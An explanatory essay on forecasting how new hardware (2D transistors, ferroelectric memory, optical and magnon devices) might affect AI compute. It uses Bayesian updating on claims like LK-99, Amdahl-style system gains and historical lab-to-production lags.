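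A measurement on a working device should count for much more than a simulation or projection. On 31 July 2023, Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published calculations suggesting that LK-99's electrons might behave in a way that favours superconductivity. Some people took this as support for the claim, but such calculations assume a crystal structure and can't show what is in a particular sample. Chip announcements often combine the two kinds of evidence, for instance a measurement of one transistor and a simulation of a whole processor. The forecaster should find out whether the headline number was measured or simulated.

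The number of working samples matters because researchers tend to report their best result. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 transistors whose speeds vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. The fastest will typically be about 25 percent faster than the average, even if the new design has no advantage. The imec team's figure of 94 percent working devices is much more informative than a single record result.

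Full disclosure lets other people find mistakes quickly. The Korean team published a recipe that laboratories could follow, but it was less open with samples. When a Korean verification committee asked for a sample in early August, the team said it would provide one only after a journal had finished reviewing its paper.

Finally, the forecaster should look at how similar claims have turned out. In 2020, *Nature* published a claim of superconductivity at 15 °C under very high pressure, and it retracted the paper in 2022. The retraction is a reason to start from a low probability that the LK-99 claim was true, though it doesn't show that the claim was false.

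### A worked update

Bayes' rule combines these tests into a single probability. In its simplest form it uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose 2 percent of announcements like LK-99 are correct, so the starting odds are 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204. The first evidence is the Korean team's data and video. The probability that the team would have evidence like this is perhaps 90 percent if the claim is true and 15 percent if it is false, because impurities and ordinary magnetism can produce similar signals. The evidence is therefore six times as likely if the claim is true, which raises the odds to 0.122, or a probability of 10.9 percent.

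Next, a laboratory fails to reproduce the effect. This would be likely if LK-99 didn't work, but could easily happen even if it did, since the recipe is difficult. Then other laboratories find that an impurity produces the main signals by itself.

| Evidence | Probability if real | Probability if not real | Ratio | Chance that the claim is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | | | 2% |
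| Team's data and video | 90% | 15% | 6 | 10.9% |
| One failed replication | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 6.1% |
| Impurity explains the signals | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.6% |

The failed replication cuts the probability by less than half, while the impurity result cuts it about tenfold. Further failed replications would lower it too, but a forecaster shouldn't multiply by 0.53 for each one. If the published recipe leaves out a necessary step, every laboratory that follows it will fail for the same reason, so ten failures would be only slightly stronger evidence against the breakthrough than one.

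The same arithmetic can check a market price. Suppose a trader accepted the sixfold ratio for the Korean data and put the chance that LK-99 was real at 45 percent. That trader must have started at 12 percent, which means believing that about one in eight such announcements is correct. A trader who started at 2 percent would have needed evidence 40 times as likely if LK-99 was real as if it was not. That ratio is hard to justify for a video that can be reproduced with a flake of weakly magnetic material.

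However, the market price can differ from the chance that the material is real. If that chance is 10.9 percent and the first replication of a real effect succeeds half the time, the first replication has only about a 5 percent chance of confirming a real effect. A question that accepts any positive replication can have a fair price above 10.9 percent, because some laboratories will report success by mistake.

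### Real but not useful

A genuine material can still be useless for computing, so a forecaster needs a second probability:

chance of a useful product = chance that the effect is real × chance that it is useful if real

The copper oxide superconductors discovered in the 1980s are real, and they work at higher temperatures than earlier ones. But Stanwyck noted that they have fewer applications because they are hard to work with. According to Scientific American's *The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That’s Fine*, besides superconducting, LK-99 would have had to carry high currents, be flexible enough to form into wire, be cheap to make, use ingredients that are easy to obtain, and have policy and funding support. Even then, the article predicted only a small gain in energy efficiency, a decade or more later.

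If each of these five conditions has a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. Multiplying this by the 10.9 percent chance that LK-99 was real gives 1.8 percent. Computing has its own requirements, such as compatibility with chip fabrication, which would lower the figure further, as would a deadline. Metaculus forecasters later gave a 0.6 percent chance that any room-temperature, ambient-pressure superconductor would be in commercial use before 2030.

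For most chip announcements, the main doubt is whether the result will be useful. Because imec and its partners measured working transistors, a forecaster might reasonably be 98 percent sure their result is real. If such transistors, assuming the result is real, have a 20 percent chance of reaching AI chips by 2035, the overall chance is 19.6 percent. A perfect replication would raise it only to 20 percent, whereas for LK-99 a confirmed replication would have raised the chance of a useful product from 1.8 to 17 percent.

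## Converting a laboratory gain into a gain for whole AI systems

A new transistor, memory cell or optical chip usually improves only part of an AI system. If the transistors that do the arithmetic use 30 percent of the energy, making them ten times as efficient leaves the other 70 percent as it was. The formula for a partial gain is

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

where f is the share of the energy that the new device affects and s is the gain within that share. To see where this comes from, set the old system's energy use to 1. The unaffected part still uses 1 − f, while the affected part falls from f to f ÷ s. In the example the new total is 0.7 + 0.03, or 0.73, so the system does 1 ÷ 0.73, or 1.37, times as much computation per joule.

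A transistor that used no energy would raise this only to 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. The formula also works for time, and computer engineers call that version Amdahl's law.

### Finding the affected share

Xinhua's *Chinese researchers create advanced transistor with ultralow power consumption* (2026) says that moving data uses 60 to 90 percent of a typical AI chip's power. That leaves 10 to 40 percent for computation, so the 30 percent in the example is plausible but towards the high end. Xinhua gives no measurement to support its range, but the range is consistent with the remark by Nvidia's Sam Stanwyck that moving data uses the vast majority of a computer's power.

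The table shows the overall gain for different shares.

| Share of energy affected | Part is 2 times as efficient | Part is 10 times as efficient | Part is 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.91 |

If moving data uses 60 percent of a system's energy and transistors use 30 percent, halving the energy for moving data saves 30 percent of the total, while making the transistors ten times more efficient saves 27 percent. When a component uses a small share of the energy, a 1,000-fold gain saves little more than a tenfold one. A forecaster will therefore often learn more from finding out what the device does in a chip than from checking the size of the reported gain.

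These shares apply to a chip, but a data centre also uses electricity for cooling, networking and other equipment. If logic uses 30 percent of a chip's energy and the chips use 70 percent of the site's, logic uses 21 percent of the site's energy (0.30 × 0.70). The tenfold better transistor then makes the site 1.23 times as energy-efficient, compared with 1.37 times for the chip alone.

### Energy gains and cost gains

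Electricity is only one of the costs of computing, so a gain in energy efficiency shrinks again when a forecaster converts it into price-performance. Suppose energy makes up 20 percent of a system's total cost. If the new transistor cuts energy use to 0.73 of its old level, the same computation costs 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.73, or 0.946, times as much as before. A dollar then buys about 6 percent more computation (1 ÷ 0.946 ≈ 1.06).

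Twenty percent may well be too high for today's accelerators. The Llama example earlier used a price of $2 per chip-hour. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, power accounts for 5 percent of that price. The same transistor would then raise price-performance by only 1.4 percent. Power's share of the cost is higher for a company that makes its own chips and doesn't pay another firm's profit margin.

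The full 1.37-fold gain applies, however, where electrical power limits how many chips a developer can run. If each chip does the same work on 27 percent less power, a data centre with a fixed power supply can run 1.37 times as many chips and do 1.37 times as much computation.

The developer still has to pay for the extra chips. If the data centre used to cost $100 million a year, including $20 million for electricity, the other $80 million rises to about $110 million while the electricity bill stays the same. The developer spends 30 percent more and gets 37 percent more computation, which is again a gain of about 6 percent per dollar. Both figures describe the same improvement, so a forecaster should use the 6 percent if money limits training runs and the 37 percent if power does, and shouldn't multiply them.

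### Two new transistors

The Peking University transistor with the claimed 40 percent speed advantage has a channel of bismuth oxyselenide, a semiconductor that forms atomically thin sheets. According to ZME Science, the gate surrounds this channel on all four sides, giving it better control of the current. The insulating layer is a related bismuth compound, and its boundary with the channel has fewer defects than those in common semiconductors. Hailin Peng's team also built small logic units from the transistors.

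The earlier estimate that this transistor does 1.56 times as much computation per joule relied on TechRadar's report that it uses 10 percent less power than 3-nanometre silicon chips. ZME Science instead reports 10 percent less energy. If that means energy per operation, the transistor does only 1.11 times as much computation per joule. If logic accounts for 30 percent of a chip's energy, the system's computation per joule rises by 12 percent based on TechRadar's report, but by 3 percent based on this reading of ZME Science's.

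The gain in speed shrinks too. Suppose an accelerator in a training run spends 40 percent of its time calculating at full speed and the rest waiting for data. Making the calculations 40 percent faster reduces the total time to 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 0.886, of what it was, so the run is about 13 percent faster.

Even these figures may overstate the gain, because the researchers' conclusion is more modest than the headline: transistors of this type "do exhibit comparable performance and energy efficiency to commercial silicon-based transistors". If "comparable" is right, s is close to 1 and there is hardly any gain to convert. Comparing one transistor with a finished chip is also difficult, because much of a chip's delay and energy use comes from its wiring.

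In November 2026, *Nature* published work on another two-dimensional transistor. The researchers grew a single crystal of titanium dioxide and transferred it onto the semiconductor sheet as the insulating layer. Kiến Thức explains that this produces a cleaner boundary, with fewer defects to trap electric charge. The researchers then stacked the two complementary types of transistor and, according to *Nature*'s summary, demonstrated working logic gates.

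The main comparison here is with a physical limit, which the new devices come close to. At room temperature, an ordinary transistor's gate voltage must change by at least about 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. The test for a working device in the imec experiment was a 100,000-fold change in current, which takes five such steps, or 0.3 volts, for a transistor at the limit. A transistor closer to the limit can therefore run on a lower supply voltage without leaking more current when it is off.

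A transistor that switches at a lower voltage could help AI chips, because the energy for each switching event is roughly proportional to the square of the voltage. Lower voltage also saves energy in the chip's wires, so it affects a larger share of the total than other transistor improvements do. But modern silicon transistors are already fairly close to the limit on how little voltage it takes to change the current tenfold. If a silicon transistor needs 65 millivolts for each tenfold change and the new one needs 60, the new one saves 25 millivolts over five such changes. On a 0.7-volt supply, that would cut switching energy by about 7 percent.

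The other possible saving comes from reducing leakage. At the static power reported earlier for inverters made this way, 50 billion of them would draw less than 0.05 watts, compared with around 1,000 watts for an accelerator. If leakage made up 20 percent of a chip's energy use, eliminating it would make the chip 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as efficient. This assumes that the transistors would still leak this little once engineers had made them small and fast enough for an accelerator. Kiến Thức reports that electronics that run continuously on a limited power supply would likely benefit, and that the work is still at the level of single devices and test circuits.

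### Two kinds of ferroelectric memory

A voltage can flip the electric polarisation of a ferroelectric material, and the polarisation stays flipped when the power is off, so its two directions can store a 0 or a 1. Because moving data uses so much of a chip's energy, better memory could in principle do more for AI than better logic.

In February 2026 another Peking University group, led by Qiu Chenguang and Peng Lianmao, reported a ferroelectric transistor that works at 0.6 volts. MForum.ru's *В Пекинском университете создали лабораторный прототип транзистора FeFET с графеновым затвором* (2026) describes the gate as a carbon nanotube 1 nanometre across, which concentrates the electric field enough to flip the ferroelectric layer at a voltage that would normally be too low.

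The size of the gain depends on which device is the baseline. Xinhua compares the new device's 0.6 volts with 0.7 volts for advanced logic and at least 5 volts for writing to flash memory. Earlier ferroelectric transistors needed more than 1.5 volts, according to Notebookcheck. If energy is proportional to the square of the voltage and nothing else changes, the new device is 1.4 times as efficient as one at 0.7 volts, 6 times as efficient as one at 1.5 volts and 69 times as efficient as one at 5 volts. MForum.ru reports a tenfold saving over the earlier ferroelectric transistors, so the new device presumably also benefits from its size or materials.

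The comparison with flash is the least relevant to AI training. Accelerators keep the data they are working on in DRAM and SRAM, and use flash mainly for longer-term storage. If writing to flash and converting between voltages used 2 percent of a system's energy, a 69-fold improvement would save just under 2 percent.

More interestingly, this memory could sit right beside the logic, since both could run at the same voltage. If that halved the energy used to move data, the system would become 1.43 times as efficient if data movement uses 60 percent of its energy, and 1.82 times if it uses 90 percent. But the researchers built one low-voltage transistor, which doesn't demonstrate this saving. A replacement for an accelerator's working memory would also need enough speed, capacity and durability. MForum.ru notes that the claims still need independent checks, and that scaling and reliability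 need more work.

Imec's June 2026 results address durability and capacity more directly. Silicon Saxony's *imec breakthroughs in ferroelectric memory research for next generation storage solutions* (2026) describes two separate devices. The first, a capacitor (the part of a memory cell that stores charge), operates at about 1.3 volts and survives at least 10¹³ cycles. The second is a vertical stack of ferroelectric transistors with five layers of memory cells.

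Imec presents the capacitor as a candidate for DRAM-like memory. Its voltage is low for a ferroelectric device, but DDR5, the current DRAM standard, already runs at 1.1 volts, so any energy saving would have to come mostly from elsewhere, such as not having to refresh the data many times a second as DRAM does. The capacitor's endurance is promising, but whether it's sufficient depends on how the chip uses the memory. A cell rewritten 100,000 times a second would reach 10¹³ cycles in a little over three years, and one rewritten a million times a second would get there in less than four months.

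The stack would mainly affect the amount and cost of memory. If memory makes up 30 percent of an accelerator's cost and accelerators make up half the cost of a data centre, memory is 15 percent of the total. Halving the price of memory would then improve price-performance by about 8 percent. Cheaper memory could also help indirectly, because chips with more memory can serve more users at once. That would probably matter more for running models than for training them, judging by the comparison between Nvidia's H100 and H200.

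Imec has not yet measured a gain for an AI system. It plans to evaluate the devices at that level next, and IO+'s *Scientists crack key barrier in AI memory technology* (2026) reports that neither device is ready for commercial production. Until imec has system-level results, a forecaster can treat the 8 percent as an example of how large the gain might be if the devices succeed.

### Computing with light

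A new device can also add overhead that the old system didn't have, as optical processors do. They are designed for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks. An optical chip encodes numbers in beams of light, passes the beams through components that change and combine them, and reads the results with light detectors. The rest of the computer is electronic, so the system has to convert data into light and back again.

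Whether this pays off depends largely on the size of the matrix. Multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix takes n² multiplications but only about 2n conversions, n on the way in and n on the way out. If one conversion uses as much energy as k electronic multiplications, then

conversion energy per multiplication = 2k ÷ n

Suppose k is 50, light does the multiplication itself with a thousandth of the energy that electronics use, and multiplication accounts for 30 percent of the system's energy.

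| Matrix size n | Conversion energy per multiplication (electronic multiplication = 1) | Gain for the multiplication | Gain for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 9.9 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 91 | 1.42 |

At a size of 100, the thousandfold advantage disappears. Actual energy use would be somewhat higher, because loading each matrix into the optical device also uses energy, and a large model has many matrices.

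HITOP, an optical system developed by Dirk Englund of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and collaborators, tries to reduce conversion overhead by making each conversion serve many calculations. Quanta Magazine's *AI Needs Enormous Computing Power. Could Light-Based Chips Help?* explained in 2024 that the system does this by spreading data across time, space and wavelengths of light. The researchers reported that HITOP could run models 25,000 times larger than earlier optical neural networks on chips.

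Zaijun Chen, one of HITOP's developers, said that it had cut energy use by a factor of 1,000. But HITOP performed about 1 trillion operations a second, roughly 1/300 of the speed Chen attributed to sophisticated Nvidia chips. To match the speed of one of those chips, a data centre would have to buy, house and connect about 300 HITOP processors.

The energy figure also needs care because researchers who report an advantage for optical systems often don't discuss the energy that powers the lasers, as Bhavin Shastri of Queen's University in Ontario told Quanta Magazine. If the lasers used a fifth as much energy as the electronic multiplications they replace, the gain for the whole system in the middle row of the table would drop from 1.37 to 1.27.

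Peter McMahon of Cornell University thinks an optical system would have to be exceptionally big to beat electronics. In his group's simulations, a large enough one made some AI models more than 1,000 times as efficient as future electronic systems within a decade. He called it perhaps a 10-year project, if it succeeds. Some of the possible long-run hardware gains in Ajeya Cotra's timelines model also come from optical computing, so HITOP's measured speed is a useful check on such hopes.

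Light may help AI systems sooner by carrying data between electronic chips than by performing computations. Lightmatter, an optical computing company, designed its Passage chip for this purpose. Such links affect only part of the 60 to 90 percent of energy that goes to moving data, because they don't help with data that moves short distances within a chip.

### The M3BOLT projection

In October 2026 the University of Michigan and the University of Wisconsin–Madison announced M3BOLT, a device that processes information with magnetic and sound waves. Infobae's *La computadora de la casa podría ser mil veces más rápida* (2026) reported that it could make computers 100 to 1,000 times faster. This figure is a projection, since the Michigan team still has to develop the materials, devices and circuits. The Wisconsin team will use simulations to study the chip's performance and find possible defects.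 DARPA, the US military's research agency, is providing up to $6 million.

M3BOLT combines a ferroelectric crystal with a thin magnetic layer of iron and gallium. An electric field changes the crystal's polarisation, which produces magnetic waves called magnons in the magnetic layer. Magnons meet little resistance, so they lose little energy as heat. The device would represent 1 and 0 by the presence or absence of magnons, and would keep its state when the power is off.

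A University of Maryland team funded by the same DARPA programme is developing a different technology. *UMD Researchers Work to ‘Spin’ Up Better Computer* (Long, 2026) reports that the team's chips could use 100 to 1,000 times less energy, the same range that the other team gives. Because the two teams give identical ranges for different devices, the numbers probably reflect the programme's goals more than either team's calculations for its own design.

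The frequency of a wave isn't the rate at which a computer can do operations. Part of the case for M3BOLT's speed is that magnetic waves can reach terahertz frequencies, hundreds of times higher than the clock rates of ordinary processors. But light oscillates at hundreds of terahertz, and HITOP, which computes with light, was still much slower than an Nvidia chip.

Laboratories have already measured some related devices. Cong, Su and colleagues (2026), in *A Magnon-Based Electric Field Controlled Magnetoelectric Device for Energy-Efficient Logic-in-Memory*, built a magnon memory that switches in less than 100 trillionths of a second, which allows more than 10 billion switches a second, a few times the clock rate of a current processor. *Magnon Field Effect Transistor* describes a magnon transistor on a ferroelectric crystal like M3BOLT's. Its on/off ratio is up to 400 percent, far below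 the ratio of 100,000 required of the imec transistors.

Another problem is that one magnon transistor had an output of only a few microvolts, about 100,000 times less than a silicon transistor's (Schirber, 2024). In a computer, each device's output must control the next device, so engineers would have to amplify the signal. The amplifying circuits would use energy, as the conversions in an optical processor do. M3BOLT may perform better than these devices, but their results are the closest thing a forecaster has to a measurement of it.

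If the projection came true, its value would depend mostly on whether M3BOLT replaced memory as well as logic. If it replaced only logic, at 30 percent of the energy, a 100-fold efficiency gain would make the whole system 1.42 times as efficient, and a 1,000-fold gain would make it 1.43 times as efficient. If it also eliminated most data movement, and so affected 90 percent of the energy, the same gains would make the system 9.2 and 9.9 times as efficient, respectively. The newsletter tuzarapost (2026) quotes Michigan's Wei Lu as saying that the team is working on low-power applications for now and that supercomputers are something to imagine for "someday".

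A forecaster could treat M3BOLT as a small chance of a large gain. If they assign a 1 percent chance to a 9.2-fold improvement in energy efficiency by some distant year, and assume no improvement otherwise, their average forecast for that year rises by about 8 percent and their median forecast does not change.

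## Estimating the years from laboratory to mass production

A new device adds nothing to a compute forecast until factories can make it in large numbers. The chip technologies below that reached mass production did so 11 to 34 years after their earliest milestones, and others never did.

Paolo Gargini, a former director of technology strategy at Intel who led the chip industry's technology roadmap, uses a rule of thumb that going from laboratory research to mass production takes 15 years (McLellan, 2017, *The Gargini Roadmap for Semiconductors*). Universities and laboratories do research for the first ten years, and chipmakers and equipment suppliers spend the other five turning the result into a product. Gargini says that more money pays for more people and equipment, "but you can't buy more time".

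### Four technologies that reached production

High-k metal gates solved a leakage problem: further shrinking would have made the silicon dioxide insulation under the gate so thin that current escaped through it. Hafnium oxide does the same job at about three times the thickness. Intel's internal research ran from about 1996 to 2003, according to *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium based transistors* in Physics Today. Intel announced in November 2003 that it had identified the right insulator and gate metals, but its engineers didn't have enough convincing data to commit to them until late 2004, as they recalled in *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, IEEE Spectrum, 2007). According to the same article, the first processors were due off the production lines before the end of 2007.

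In a FinFET, the channel that carries the current is a vertical fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. Digh Hisamoto invented an early version in 1989. Intel disclosed its own version, Tri-Gate, in 2002 and planned to be ready for volume production by the end of 2011.

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints chip patterns with light of a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. Hiroo Kinoshita made his first EUV pattern in 1985, and when he reported it the next year, his audience treated it as "a big fish story" (Kinoshita, 2005). ASML shipped prototype machines in 2006 and a pre-production machine in 2010. The first product made with EUV, a Samsung phone, went on sale in 2019, according to ASML's own history of the project, *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022).

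Gate-all-around transistors extend the FinFET's gate to the fourth side of the channel. Gargini predicted in 1998 that transistors would eventually take this form, although McLellan says nobody then knew how to build one. TSMC's first gate-all-around process, N2, was close to high-volume production in February 2025, according to Koch and Patel's *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory, CFET* (2025). Samsung had started earlier.

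| Technology | Earliest milestone | Manufacturer's milestone | Volume product | Years from earliest | Years from manufacturer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gate | Intel starts research, about 1996 | Intel identifies the materials, 2003 | 2007 | 11 | 4 |
| FinFET | Hisamoto's version, 1989 | Intel discloses Tri-Gate, 2002 | 2011 | 22 | 9 |
| EUV lithography | First pattern, 1985 | ASML ships prototypes, 2006 | 2019 | 34 | 13 |
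| Gate-all-around | Gargini's prediction, 1998 | | About 2025 | 27 | |

The milestones aren't strictly comparable, since one is the start of a research programme and another is only a prediction, but the time left before mass production clearly depends on how developed a technology already is. Gargini's 15-year figure is also optimistic for three of the four technologies, counting from the earliest milestone.

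Insiders tend to predict volume production too early. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, once said that it would begin in 2006. *Development of element technologies for EUVL* (Kinoshita, Watanabe and Harada, 2015), published 30 years after Kinoshita's first EUV pattern, said that volume production of memory chips was expected the following year. The first commercial product came in 2019.

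### Technologies that didn't

IBM's Josephson computer never reached production, although IBM had built real devices and they were very fast. A forecaster who looked only at the four technologies above would conclude that every promising technology eventually reaches production.

A Josephson junction is two superconductors separated by a very thin insulator, and it can act as a low-power switch. Mody's *Between research and development* (2016) recounts how Juri Matisoo of IBM demonstrated one in 1966 that switched in less than a nanosecond. By the early 1980s, about 125 people were working on a computer built from such junctions, at a cost of about $20 million a year.

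In 1980 IBM asked a committee to compare Josephson chips with silicon over the next 15 years. The committee estimated that a Josephson chip could someday be three to six times as fast as a silicon chip at the same power. It also found that silicon had improved more than anyone expected when the programme began. A task force then voted on the programme's future, and 12 of its 15 members wanted to cancel it. IBM gave a new director two years to make the technology work, but a second comparison was less favourable to Josephson chips, and the company cancelled the project on 23 September 1983.

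According to *Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986), IBM ended its Josephson computer project mainly because semiconductors were improving rapidly and a fast memory for the machine was difficult to design. Another problem was that every switch had to reset between clock cycles, and the chance of a failed reset rose exponentially with clock speed. Fixing this meant giving up some of the speed that justified the project. Japan's government funded its own Josephson programme from 1981 to 1989 and reached the same conclusion as IBM.

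IBM had already abandoned an earlier superconducting switch, the cryotron, which Dudley Buck of MIT presented in 1955. *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012) reports that IBM had about 100 people on the project by the end of 1956. Six years later, it was getting good yields only for circuits of about 30 cryotrons, and it ended the project in 1965. EUV's unsuccessful rival, soft X-ray proximity lithography, prints through a mask held just above the wafer. Researchers worked on it from the early 1980s until about 2000, according to Bits&Chips' *The prehistory of EUV*.

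Carbon nanotube and graphene transistors have not yet reached mass production, though laboratories have made nanotube transistors since the late 1990s. McLellan recalls a course around 2015 at which academics presented nanotubes and other candidates for future chips, and industry engineers replied that none would be ready for mass production before about 2025. That forecast has held up well. In 2017 Gargini still expected nanotubes to become the long-term replacement for today's transistors, if engineers could solve the manufacturing problems.

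Physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, in 2004. Nvidia's Sam Stanwyck cited it in an interview with The Decoder as a promising material that took decades to have a commercial impact. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk described a transistor made at Tsinghua University from graphene and molybdenum disulphide, with a reported size of 0.34 nanometres, but pointed out that making one transistor is a long way from putting hundreds of billions on a chip.

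With these five included, four of nine technologies reached volume production, and only high-k metal gates did so within 15 years of their earliest milestone. The median lag for the four successes is about 25 years. The full list has no median yet because more than half of the technologies haven't reached volume production. Even four in nine probably overstates the success rate, because the list includes only failures famous enough for someone to have written their history.

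The previous sections used a 20 percent chance that transistors like imec's reach AI chips by 2035, nine years after the demonstration. The odds are better once a manufacturer has a working version. Of the three successes with a manufacturer's milestone, two reached mass production within nine years of it. If half of all technologies at that stage succeed, which is a guess, the chance of production within nine years is ½ × ⅔, or 33 percent. The imec transistors are arguably at an earlier stage, so 20 percent seems reasonable.

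### What takes the time

Finding a suitable material can be easier than manufacturing with it. For high-k gates, the industry quickly settled on hafnium-based oxides, according to Semiconductor Digest, but fitting them into transistors that factories could make was much harder. Two-dimensional materials now face the same problem. Koch and Patel's review of a December 2024 conference describes the work involved well, although imec's June 2026 results have since advanced some of it.

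Most researchers grew thin sheets of the material on sapphire and then moved them onto silicon, a step too awkward for mass production. Samsung grew the sheets directly on a 200 mm wafer, but they stuck so poorly that the team had to hold each crystal down with tiny clips. The channels were 500 nanometres long, whereas a modern chip needs channels closer to 10 or 20 nanometres.

Engineers connect metal to silicon by forming a conductive compound of the two, which they can't do with a two-dimensional material that contains no silicon. They can instead add impurities to the sheet, but this easily destroys its crystal structure. TSMC found a way to add impurities for one of the two types of transistor. It also found that an ordinary chemical step, harmless to silicon, changed the voltage at which its two-dimensional transistors switched on. After a surprise like this, engineers may have to return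 to an earlier step.

About 94 percent of the imec devices worked, which is a good yield for research. But if failures are independent, only about 0.2 percent of circuits with 100 such transistors would work (0.94¹⁰⁰). A chip with 100 billion transistors has an even chance of containing no faulty ones only if the failure rate is at most about 7 in a trillion. Spare circuits relax this requirement, but Koch and Patel report that today's chips need defect rates below one per trillion electrical connections.

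A chip has to keep working reliably for years. IBM made its early Josephson junctions from a lead alloy so soft that other metals could seep into it and change the junctions' properties, even in storage at room temperature. Engineers can speed up ageing by running test chips hot and at high voltage. But with an unfamiliar material, they first have to learn how accelerated ageing relates to ageing in ordinary use.

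**Design tools.** Chip designers need software that accurately predicts how the new transistors will behave, but the data for it come from devices that are still changing. Benschop said that after EUV machines became available, chipmakers needed another one or two generations of manufacturing technology to learn to use them fully. They had to adapt the design software, the masks and the light-sensitive coatings together.

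The light source was the main obstacle to mass production with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML had to hit 50,000 droplets of tin a second with a laser, twice each, and produce 250 watts of light before a machine could process 125 wafers an hour. A slower machine would have made each chip too expensive. Even after the technology worked, ASML expected to make only about 60 machines in 2022, up from 40, mainly because its suppliers had limited capacity.

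### How long a lead lasts

Silicon keeps improving while engineers work through these stages. At the same 2024 conference, Intel showed a silicon transistor with a gate only 6 nanometres long. Engineers had thought that silicon transistors with gates shorter than about 10 nanometres would leak too much current, and this expected leakage was a large part of the case for two-dimensional materials. Koch and Patel expect the result to delay those materials, since chipmakers won't risk a complicated new technology until they have no alternative.

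The cost of waiting is easy to calculate. If the baseline doubles every T years, it improves by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. A device with a fixed lead of G over today's chips has lost it when the baseline has improved by the same factor, so

years a lead lasts = T × log₂(G)

If the baseline doubles every 2.1 years, a tenfold lead lasts about 7 years (2.1 × 3.32). The lead lasts 5.7 years if the baseline grows by 50 percent a year, and 8.8 years if it grows by 30 percent.

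| Years to mass production | Improvement in the baseline | What remains of a 10-fold lead | What remains of a 1,000-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.2 times | 1.9 | 192 |
| 10 | 27 times | 0.37 | 37 |
| 15 | 141 times | 0.07 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 736 times | 0.01 | 1.4 |

After Gargini's 15 years, the tenfold device would have only 7 percent of the performance of the chips then on sale. This calculation should use the gain for the whole system. If a 1,000-fold improvement in logic makes a system 1.43 times as efficient, the lead is about 13 months, not 21 years.

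At this doubling time, a three- to sixfold lead over the silicon of 1980 would have lasted the Josephson computer 3.3 to 5.4 years. Silicon improved at a different rate then, and the committee may already have allowed for some of that improvement. But IBM's Lewis Branscomb said in 1982 that he would know whether the technology had commercial significance "in the 1990s", which was too long to wait for a lead of that size.

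The rule fails if the new technology also improves. If its performance doubles every 3 years while the baseline doubles every 2.1, the gap closes much more slowly, and a tenfold lead lasts 3.32 ÷ (1/2.1 − 1/3), or about 23 years. If the new technology improves as fast as the baseline, the lead never disappears, but improving that fast is hard before there are sales to pay for the research.

The 2.1-year doubling time includes better chip designs as well as better transistors. A new transistor that fits into ordinary chips can use those designs too, so its competitor is the silicon transistor, which improves more slowly. TSMC's N2 process offers a 30 percent cut in power over the previous generation, a 1.43-fold gain in efficiency. If a generation lasts three years, efficiency doubles every 5.8 years and a tenfold lead over silicon lasts 19 years. The 2.1-year doubling time is a better guide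 for something like an optical processor, which can't simply use the designs and software written for electronic chips.

The rule also gives the wrong answer for technologies that become part of silicon chips. Intel said that its Tri-Gate transistors performed up to 37 percent better at low voltage than its previous generation. By the formula, a lead of that size lasts less than a year, which would make nine years of development look pointless. But Intel added Tri-Gate to chips that were improving in other ways, and presented the design as a way to keep Moore's law going. Yen makes the same claim for EUV in *EUV lithography*. These inventions helped keep the baseline rising, so comparing them with it counts their gains on both sides of the comparison.

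All four successes in the reference class were additions to silicon manufacturing. The two superconducting computers would have replaced it, and nanotubes and graphene would replace at least the silicon channel. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, but a forecaster should probably give better odds to a device that chipmakers can add to an existing production line.

### Whether AI will shorten the lag

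AI tools already speed up parts of chip design. The best measured example is the Nvidia tool mentioned earlier, which does ten months of circuit adaptation overnight. Nvidia's Bill Dally said in 2026 that its results match or beat human designs on size, power and delay, but this is one task at one company. Google's Jeff Dean forecasts that AI will shorten the whole 18-month design cycle to weeks. Investors seem to agree, and the startup Ricursive Intelligence has raised $335 million to automate chip design.

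Suppose Dean is right and design takes one month. If design now accounts for 18 months of a 15-year lag, the lag falls only to 13.6 years, because the other stages take as long as before. Speeding up a single component of a chip has a similarly limited effect. The baseline still improves 88-fold over those 13.6 years, so a fixed tenfold lead would disappear well before mass production.

Larger time savings would have to come from the ten years of research. AI could suggest materials, simulate how they behave next to a contact or insulator, and choose which experiment to run next. If this halved the research time as well, the total lag would be 8.6 years. The high-k case is a reason for caution, because choosing hafnium took much less time than making it work. There are no measurements yet of AI shortening the whole path from a new transistor material to a product.

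Factory construction and reliability testing are harder to speed up. Software can help plan a factory or spot a likely failure earlier, but builders still have to install the machines, and some tests require months of operation. More money can't eliminate these delays either. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to help fund ASML's EUV research in 2012, and the first product still took another seven years. Demand for AI chips may improve a new technology's odds of reaching mass production more than it shortens the wait, because buyers will now pay for solutions that were too expensive for ordinary computing.

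AI tools also speed up progress in silicon. If they cut the time a new device takes to go from the laboratory to mass production from 15 years to 10, but also shorten silicon's doubling time from 2.1 years to 1.4, silicon still improves 141-fold before the device arrives, and the device is no more competitive than it would have been without the tools.

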